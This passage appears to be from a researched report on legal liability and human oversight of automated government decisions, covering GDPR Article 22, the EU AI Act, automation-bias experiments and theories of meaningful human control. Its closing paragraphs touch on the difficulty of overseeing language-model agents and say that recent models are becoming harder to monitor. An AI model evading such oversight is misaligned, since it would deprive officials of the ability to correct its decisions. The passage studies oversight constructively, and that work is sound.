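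Spanish law is less demanding. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines an automated act as one that an authority performs entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. Before using such a system, the authority must name the body or bodies that will specify, program, maintain and supervise it, check its quality and, where appropriate, audit its source code. The authority must also state which body is responsible if someone appeals.

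So a Spanish authority can comply with Article 41 without any official reviewing individual cases, but it must make clear whom a claimant can sue and which department supervises the program. The article sets no penalty. Under Spain's general rules, a formal defect makes a decision voidable only if the decision cannot achieve its purpose without the missing element, or if the person was left unable to defend herself. Compensation does not depend on Article 41, since Spanish authorities must pay for harm that people have no duty to bear. Naming a supervisor is more useful for obtaining evidence, because the supervisor is the obvious person to ask for the test reports.

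### Article 22 and a credit score

EU law has had a rule on fully automated decisions since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Decisions to refuse someone a benefit or end their employment clearly have such effects.

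Three exceptions greatly narrow this rule. Automation is allowed if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Public authorities mostly rely on the second. The authorising law must include suitable measures to protect people's rights, but it need not require human involvement in every decision. Sforna notes that the Council of State relied on the general rule in Article 22 and did not mention the exceptions. She quotes another scholar's conclusion that Italian judges have imposed more protection than Europe does.

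Other countries have made similar compromises. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents, of which 20 prohibit or restrict decisions taken solely by automated means. Several, including laws in Brazil and Québec, allow all such decisions but give people rights afterwards, often including the right to have a human review the case. This review gives humans some control, but it happens only if the person asks for it and comes too late to prevent the refusal.

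Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an authority can try to evade it by having an official sign them. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in case C-634/21 in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, neither firm would have been answerable under Article 22, because SCHUFA had produced the score but the lender had refused the loan.

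The ruling concerned a private company, but its reasoning also fits public offices well. Suppose a job centre's software scores 5,000 people for a training course, and officials depart from its recommendation in 40 cases. Officials signed all 5,000 decisions, but a court could easily find that the scores determined them. The centre would then need a law authorising full automation, and might well lack one because it thought the software was only supporting officials' decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that the judgment replaces a clear test, whether a human took part, with an uncertain one, how much the score influenced that person. A claimant with only her own file will struggle to prove influence, because she needs figures like those 40 departures, which the authority holds.

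The consequences of a breach are heavier than under the national rules. The data protection authority can order the processing to stop. It can also impose a fine of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and German federal law largely exempts them.

People can also claim damages under Article 82, which covers both financial loss and distress. The defendant is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, which here will usually be the authority. In case C-300/21 the Court of Justice held that liability requires actual damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. In C-667/21 it held that liability depends on fault, which the court presumes unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that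 caused the damage.

This could be the best route for a misplaced teacher. If no law authorised the ministry to place people by model alone, it breached Article 22, and it can hardly deny responsibility for its own decision to automate. Careful testing of the model is no defence. Her difficulty is causation, because the breach was the absence of a human decision and she must show that she lost the job as a result.

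### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closest to banning software that people cannot control, but it does not cover all the software authorities use. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This excludes programs that only execute rules written by humans, such as the Rome software and, very probably, Robodebt's averaging.

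Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. For public authorities, the list in Annex III includes systems that assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or that grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers recruiting and managing staff, admitting and grading students, and various uses in policing, migration, asylum and the courts. It does not cover building permits or commercial licences. A system in a listed field can be exempt if it performs only a minor or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A model that ranks teachers by predicted suitability would be high-risk because it selects staff and profiles them.

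The provider, who develops the system, has to make control possible. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A firm may not put a high-risk system on the market unless it allows this oversight. The Italian ministry writes its own software, so it would be both the provider and the user.

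The authority that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must exercise this control. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls them. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

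Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The authority must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the regulator. The assessment could be the most valuable document in a claimant's case. An authority that predicted the error in its assessment cannot call it unforeseeable, and leaving out a risk that any competent reader would have seen is evidence of carelessness.

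All this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it. Its preamble cites delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national regulators. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Only one of the standards had been published by October.

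The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A ministry that introduces a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without having to meet the Act's oversight duties. The GDPR and national law would still apply.

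A provider that ignores Article 14, or a deployer that ignores Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 27 is not on the list of breaches that carry this maximum, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. As with the GDPR, each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. Fining a ministry may achieve little, because the money moves from one public account to another and none of it reaches the teacher.

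The Act does not give claimants a right to compensation or make the decision void. National courts have to decide whether a breach has either effect. Where liability depends on fault, carelessness is much easier to prove if the authority assigned nobody to oversee the system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would also have helped claimants prove causation, by letting courts presume in some cases that such a breach had led to the harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

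### From an unlawful decision to compensation

If the September teachers persuade a court that the ministry had no right to use its model, all 40 decisions are unlawful, however carefully the ministry tested it. The teachers can also establish fault fairly easily, because somebody chose to put an unlawful system into service. The ministry's remaining defence is that the law was unclear at the time. That defence may sometimes succeed for a few years, while judges work out what human control means.

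The court then has to ask what would have happened otherwise. If the law ranks teachers by points, anyone can work it out. Perhaps 28 of the 40 would have had the post they wanted, and those 28 recover their pay. The other 12 suffered the same unlawful treatment but lost nothing, and can claim at most for distress under the GDPR. If the law leaves suitability to the ministry's judgement, nobody knows what a human official would have decided, and the ministry can say she would probably have chosen the same people.

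It would be strange for that argument to succeed, since the ministry created the uncertainty by leaving the human out. A court could respond by requiring the ministry to prove that a lawful procedure would have led to the same decision. Italian law already puts a comparable burden on authorities by presuming fault, and in both situations the authority has the files. Without such a rule, the ban on uncontrolled software would protect people best in simple cases, where an outsider can spot the error anyway.

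The ban also affects many more people than the 40. If the ministry could not control the model, it placed all 100,000 teachers unlawfully, including those who are happy where they are and have moved house. Time limits prevent most of the disruption, because people in Italy normally have 60 days to ask an administrative court for annulment, and after that a placement is usually safe. But a judge who knows that one ruling could unsettle a whole school year will be tempted to find that the ministry had enough control.

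The required control might not be hard to find. Suppose the ministry had weekly error reports, a way to stop the program and a trained team with the power to change any placement, and still no one noticed the flaw in September. Then the ministry met the condition, and its use of the model was lawful. The teachers would need another reason why it should pay them, such as strict liability.

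## Whether a human reviewer really controls the decision

In that example the ministry had a trained team with the power to change any placement, and the team still missed the flaw. A court will find that the ministry kept control if it asks only whether the team existed. To judge whether the team could have caught the error, the court needs to know how well people check the work of software.

Those who would ban uncontrollable software usually accept it once an official reviews the results. If the review changes nothing, their rule permits the systems it was meant to exclude. Those who think liability ends where control ends would treat a reviewed decision as controlled and hold the official at fault for it, even if she had no more influence over it than over a placement the software made overnight. The quality of review matters much less under strict liability.

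### What governments ask of reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* sorts 41 policy documents by what they require of the human. The 20 that restrict "solely" automated decisions require the least, since on a literal reading any human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction. Another 14 say that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the software's recommendations. Ten of these concern risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. Developers and users of those scores answered critics by pointing out that staff could override a score. The last seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself.

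Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably review automated decisions. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges therefore use their power to disagree without improving the decisions. Explaining the software may not help either, because in some experiments explanations made people trust even wrong recommendations more.

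Part of the problem is that authorities often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation", and Green adds that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. The argument is weaker when the law allows only one right answer, because a reviewer can then recalculate the result, as anyone with the rankings could have done in Rome.

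Green's second objection is that a duty of oversight can do harm by reassuring the public about software that nobody should be using, and by moving responsibility from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. He gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no point in consulting it.

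Later work mostly supports him. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does. They cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the software was better than the people, but combining the two improved performance when the people were better.

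Comparing an official who uses software with the software alone sets a demanding standard, because she can do worse than the software and still do better than she would have done without it. The comparison also provides little information about the event that leads to a claim for damages, in which the software gets one person's case wrong and the reviewer lets the error through.

### What reviewers do when the software is wrong

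Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public decisions in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. In the first, 605 people assessed teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. But participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

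The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the child benefits scandal. They showed no automation bias, and the effect of ethnicity disappeared too, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to discrimination.

These results are less reassuring than they sound, because the experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. If officials accept bad advice from both equally often, they don't favour the algorithm, but the teacher still loses her job when they follow that advice. The second experiment also suggests that some reviewers correct errors selectively, leaving the people most exposed to prejudice with the least protection.

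Whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Thirteen studies are not many, but they give reason to distrust any claim about officials that rests on studies of online workers.

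A larger experiment with experienced staff still found a strong effect. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. These caseworkers do not decide claims, but they work with the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the scheme. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could vary how many wrong ones each person saw.

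The chatbot generally helped. Caseworkers on their own got 49% of the answers right, and those with the most accurate chatbots did 27 percentage points better. The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 35 questions where at least some people had seen one. Unaided caseworkers got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided group answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so many people evidently gave up an answer they would have found by themselves.

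The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, with no significant difference in agreement between good chatbots and bad ones. Years of experience made little difference. They also rejected good advice, since those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions.

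Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so an official with the rulebook open might catch more errors. But conditions in an office could also be worse than in the study, because the researchers chose well-written suggestions and participants did not have to question the chatbot themselves. About 37% of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are busy and distracted too.

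The effort needed to disagree with a system also affects whether a reviewer does so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Offices often make disagreeing harder. According to Green, some American agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval before staff may override a risk score. These requirements discourage careless overrides, but they also mean that a tired official can finish sooner by agreeing.

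However, officials do not always defer. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that child welfare workers seldom changed a decision to match the score. The workers attributed the differences to the algorithm giving too much weight to a family's history and taking no account of context. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each jobseeker would be out of work. They hoped the caseworkers would spend more effort on those at risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers changed their behaviour in ways that were not intended.

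Neither group simply approved whatever the software produced. A child welfare worker who disregards the score is making her own decision, and if it is wrong, the ordinary rules on human error apply. But an authority cannot assume from this that reviewers will correct the software's mistakes, so it has to find out how its own staff react to the system.

### Two hundred files in seven hours

Workload limits how thoroughly an official can review decisions, whatever her psychology. Suppose a benefits office gives one official 200 draft decisions to approve in each seven-hour shift. If she takes no breaks and does no other work, she has 126 seconds for each file. Opening the file and recording the outcome might take 30 seconds. In the remaining 96 seconds she can read roughly 380 words, which is less than a full page.

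In that time, she can check whether the name and date of birth match the application, whether the income in the draft matches the payslip, and whether the reason given belongs to the rule it cites. She cannot ring an employer, read a medical report or find an error that is not in the file. A reviewer in Rome would have seen a qualified teacher assigned to a post on that teacher's list and noticed nothing wrong, because the mistake concerned other teachers whom the program had skipped. Finding it required comparing all the teachers, which a computer could have done in a second.

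The reviewer could give most files one minute and spend 20 minutes on each of 11. Suppose the software gets six files a day wrong and a one-minute look reveals none of them. If she picks her 11 files at random, she will find about one of the 18 errors the software makes every three days. She would find far more errors if the office marked the files in which the software was least certain or the claimant had disputed the facts. Spending 20 minutes on every file would take nearly 67 hours a day, so the office would need ten officials instead of one, and the software would probably save it very little.

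In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which the system decides in practice and a person rubber-stamps the result. One of his examples is police searching air passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from booking records and social media. In theory an officer can ignore the algorithm, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to test whether the algorithm works. He also cites an estimate that a border guard in the EU has only 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

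The SCHUFA judgment made it harder to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions in this way, but courts still need a means of recognising quasi-automation.

Wagner suggests seven things to look at:

- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified she is for it
- how much legal liability she bears if it goes wrong
- what support she gets, especially if the work is distressing or needs long concentration
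- whether she must adapt to the system or the system was designed to serve her
- whether she has all the relevant information
- whether she has the authority to change the decision and regularly does so.

Wagner suspects that when an organisation places heavy liability on an operator, it may have put her there mainly to bear that liability, although people usually expect responsibility to make someone more careful. His criteria are matters of degree, and he gives no score at which a decision becomes human. An official with 200 files to review might have good qualifications and full authority but lack the time to use either.

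His last test, how often she overrules the software, is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. Suppose she overrules it in ten files a day. If two of those were among its six daily errors and the other eight were correct, the office now issues 12 wrong decisions a day instead of six, although her record looks like independent judgement. Green objects to counting overrides for this reason. He would say that an authority that distrusts its software enough to want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. A very low rate may mean either that the official is not looking or that there is little to find. The override rate is useful only if somebody later checks a sample of her decisions.

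The 126 seconds result from a manager's decision about how many files one person should review, and anyone can calculate the figure in advance. A claimant who bases her case on the authority's earlier choices could therefore use the staffing plan as evidence of fault without needing to understand the software.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. By taking the blame, that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

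One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' serious mistakes. But automation had done most of the flying until then, and it handed over control at the hardest moment, to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

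Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. The firms that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but he holds the chief and the firms more responsible because they chose to introduce an unreliable tool in a city with a large Black population, although it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

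Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, give the example of a public employee in a personnel department who uses software that rates job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it in every case, give her too little time to assess candidates herself, and have not trained her to recognise the cases it does not suit. When a rejected applicant asks why, she can honestly say that the rating seemed the fairest method available. That is a poor answer because she does not know that the software was wrong for this job, and blaming her does not produce a better one. Her managers and the developer could explain, but the applicant may have no right to question them.

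In a damages claim under a fault rule, it can help the claimant to have an official to blame. In Germany, where the state takes over liability for an official's negligence, a reviewer who signed without reading the file may supply the fault that was missing in the Nuremberg traffic-light case. If the court accepts that nobody could have reviewed the file properly in 126 seconds, it may excuse the reviewer, and the claim then fails unless the court finds fault in whoever set the workload. Fairness to the reviewer can therefore conflict with compensating the person she wrongly refused. Italian courts can avoid this conflict because they can find the organisation at fault without condemning anyone in it. Whether the authority may then recover the money from the reviewer is a separate question.

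### When review works

The best evidence that staff can catch a machine's errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family before deciding whether to investigate, and for a time the fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the score influenced staff in general, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green mentions the study as an exception to the general pattern.

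Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, the call takers had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records, so they had other information to weigh against the score. The caseworkers had only a short description of a client and their own memory of the rules.

Two randomised trials in the same field support the idea that extra information matters. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave some child-protection workers access to a risk score and found that injuries to children fell by 29%. Workers who had the score looked more closely at information that complemented it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. The supervisors placed more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and gave them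 more services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had grown.

In these three studies, officials made their own decisions using the score as one piece of evidence, rather than approving a queue of finished drafts. The results are good evidence for this kind of decision support, but they do not show that the official with 200 files would catch many errors. The trials also measured whether children were safer on average, which could be true even if some families were wrongly investigated because of a bad score.

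Training probably helps somewhat. Green cites older research in which it reduced automation bias without removing it. He sees more promise in asking reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the software's suggestion. They would have to study the file first, which would hardly be possible in 126 seconds.

Working conditions may matter as much as skill. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, time pressure can make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a problem with the EU's Act: it makes the provider of a system responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, although many of the causes lie in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can add an on-screen warning but cannot reduce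 reviewers' caseloads. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a claimant can seldom prove that bias affected a particular decision when nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

An authority cannot settle the matter by asking its staff whether the software helps. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The software suggested questions to put to claimants and employers. The officials who used it rated it highly, but they worked no better or faster than colleagues without it. The agency would have judged the software a success if it had relied on their opinions or on a comparison with its old records.

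Green would require an authority to show that human review works before relying on it. In the first stage of his proposal, the authority must explain in writing why the software suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, starting with quick, cheap ones with members of the public and then moving to the staff who will use the system. The software should have a smaller role the more discretion the decision needs and the less reliable the software is. Green would let reliable software decide largely alone when little discretion is needed, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the second stage, the authority publishes its case, and the public or an elected body must approve it. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

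Approval by an elected council does not make a reviewer more accurate, and a small authority may find it hard to run experiments for every program it buys. But it can test its reviewers cheaply once they start work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary bags and recording who notices. A benefits office could add five invented files with known errors to the 200 an official reviews each day, and remove them before any letter goes out. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If the official had caught only 30 of the errors, the office would know that her signature gave claimants little protection, and would struggle to argue otherwise in court.

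## How much control should be enough for responsibility

An official who catches 30 of every 100 planted errors has some control over the software's decisions. Most people would want her to have more before blaming her for the other 70, and a court might want more before letting the office keep using the software. Deciding how much is enough requires knowing which kind of control is missing, because "control" covers several abilities and an authority can have one without the others.

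### Foreseeing, understanding, stopping and correcting

Suppose a statute requires a small council to use a national computer program to decide housing applications. The council's clerks have noticed that the program rejects every applicant with a hyphen in their surname. They can foresee the next rejection with certainty, but they don't know why it happens, and only the ministry can stop the program or reverse its decisions.

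When a school fills its last ten places by lottery, everyone understands how the draw works, but nobody can predict the result. If the rules make the draw final as soon as it takes place, the head teacher cannot stop or correct it either.

An immigration officer may be able to switch off a model used to tell airlines which passengers to turn away. She can do this before any flight, but she cannot predict or explain the refusals. If a refusal makes a passenger miss his sister's funeral, the officer cannot undo that.

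An authority may also be able to correct a decision that nobody foresaw, could explain or had a chance to stop. For example, an appeals office that first hears of a wrongly refused benefit in a letter of complaint can still decide the case again and pay the arrears.

The abilities to prevent harm, understand a decision and correct it matter to different legal questions. Negligence depends mainly on whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm. An authority must understand a decision to give reasons for it, and a court may annul a decision that lacks reasons. The ability to correct affects the size of the loss, since a claimant refunded within a week loses little, while one whose refusal is reversed after a year may have lost her flat. When an authority pleads that it had no control, a court should therefore ask which ability it lacked and whether the claim depends on it. In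 a negligence claim, for example, it hardly matters that officials could not explain the model if they ignored 300 complaints.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one, intended for civilian machines as well.

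They first argue that a person is not in control merely because she is present, if all she does is press a button when a light comes on. They add that helping to cause the result is not enough either if she cannot judge what the system can do.

Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Their example of a failure is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. Checking whether a system tracks the right thing requires asking what it would have done if the facts had been different.

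Most of the relevant reasons for a public authority's decision are in the statute, and the authority can test whether its model responds to them even if it doesn't understand how the model works. A benefits office could take 500 old applications, change only the applicant's nationality and run them again. If nationality is legally irrelevant, the results should stay the same. The office could then raise every applicant's income, which should change many of the results. These tests could be done in an afternoon and would expose the crudest failures, but they could miss a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for nationality.

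A person can get a good result from an algorithm without controlling it. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man with misguided ideas about his ideal partner who joins an experiment on a dating app without understanding it. The app gives him the match its algorithm rates worst. She suits him, but he would have turned her down if he had known how the app chose her.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to see that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for it, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The same could easily happen in a benefits office. The supplier's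 engineers know that the model does badly with self-employed people and expect the office to check, but the head of the office has read only the brochure and doesn't know about the weakness.

A drunk driver's responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. Tracing extends this argument to choices that several people share. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible.

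Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision or guarantees that decisions are lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon. Similarly, the ministry controlled the Rome program while the program applied the ministry's misreading of the rules.

The theory sets a demanding standard for moral responsibility, which should not be applied directly to compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An official's lack of meaningful control is a good reason not to punish her, but a much weaker reason to deny compensation to the person she refused.

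### What Dutch benefits officials lacked

*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) sets out conditions for holding individuals responsible when governments automate decisions. The person must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must also be free from coercion, in control of how she decides, and informed enough to be aware of the consequences. Ignorance does not excuse her if she caused it herself or was negligent.

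They apply these conditions to the self-learning model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Each month it scored new applications on several dozen indicators. Officials examined those that scored above 0.8, together with the highest scores below that line, as far as staff numbers allowed. The system approved the rest automatically. Its developers had deliberately made non-Dutch nationality raise the score. The model also adjusted its weights based on what officials found, so a mistaken finding of fraud could affect later scores.

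The officials had limited control. They decided whether a flagged family had committed fraud, but they saw only the total score, not the factors behind it, and could not choose to leave a flagged case alone. Some told their managers about the harm the procedure was doing. The department's legal advice was that the tax authority was merely applying the law.

Sattlegger and colleagues argue that developers and senior managers had a duty to enable officials to use the model responsibly. But looking back, they cannot satisfactorily divide the blame among individuals, because nobody had organised the work so that anyone would meet all the conditions for responsibility. They also hold that only human beings can be morally responsible, which rules out blaming the tax authority itself.

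The law of damages can require an organisation to pay even if no one in it meets all three conditions for blame. For that purpose, the conditions are most useful as a list of what the authority should have given its staff. If it gave them a score without reasons and no freedom to depart from the procedure, it created the lack of control that it might later want to use as a defence.

### Two courts on software that changes its own rules

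In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, considered a law that let authorities decide individual cases solely by algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). The challengers feared that a self-learning program would revise its own rules, so that the authority would no longer know which rules it had applied.

The Council upheld the law, partly because the law permits only algorithms that apply rules and criteria the controller has set in advance. The Council also relied on several safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals within the administration is entitled to a decision that does not rest solely on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

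The Council then added the limit that the controller must have command of the processing and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled their case. A decision must therefore not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

Under an EU directive, national units compare airline passengers' booking data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), describes these criteria as abstract profiles, based on past and current investigations, for finding suspects whom the police do not yet know. In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19) that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without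 human intervention or review.

The court's reasons concerned people's ability to understand the program as well as changes to it. If nobody could tell why a program had picked out a passenger, the officer checking the match would have no basis for doing so. The passenger might also be unable to challenge the match in court, for instance as discriminatory.

This ruling is stricter than the French one in one respect. The French limit applies only when an authority relies on the algorithm alone, so an authority can avoid it by adding a genuine human decision. The EU ruling bars self-revising systems even though officers must individually review every match. But it interprets a directive about air passengers and does not govern benefits or school posts. The Dutch fraud score is a clear example of what worried the judges, but it might have fallen outside both rulings because officials examined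 the flagged claims and the score did not concern air passengers.

Neither court banned all learned models. Staff can train a model on past cases, approve it and keep it fixed until they approve a new version. A fixed model can still be as hard to explain as one that keeps changing. If it is, a French authority could not rely on it alone, because the authority owes the person a detailed explanation. It is less clear whether the passenger directive would allow such a model, because the court prohibited unsupervised change but based part of its reasoning on opacity.

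### Where to measure control

A rule that requires a minimum level of control must also specify what the authority has to control. A court could assess the authority's control over the decision in the claimant's own case, over the system as a whole, or over the choice to adopt the system.

In the Rome case, no official controlled the individual decision, but the ministry controlled the system and whether to use it. Requiring control over the individual decision would excuse the ministry in one of the easiest cases for holding it responsible.

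The Dutch fraud score gives the opposite result. An official examined each flagged claim, so on paper somebody controlled every accusation. But the model changed its own weights without adequate human oversight, and Sattlegger and colleagues found no indication that anyone had evaluated and redesigned it. The decision to adopt it was open to criticism from the start, because people had chosen to use nationality as a factor and to let the model revise itself. A court that looked only at the single decision would wrongly find more control here than in Rome.

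It is hard even to identify a single decision when an agent built on a language model handles a case. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and an agent uses one to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as email. Suppose a benefits office has an agent collect evidence for claims. The agent writes to a woman's old address asking for a payslip, waits ten days and drafts a refusal. The official who reviews the draft sees that the payslip is missing and that the draft cites the correct rule, so she signs it. Her approval should not be surprising, since reviewers tend to miss even errors that are in front of them.

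Controlling the system as a whole is also difficult. The office can test the agent on invented claims, but real claimants will write things that no tester thought of. Test results also go out of date when the supplier replaces the underlying model. The French ruling does not strictly cover this, because the supplier's staff, not the algorithm, make the change. But an office that has not checked the new version knows as little about it as if the software had rewritten its own rules. Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor.

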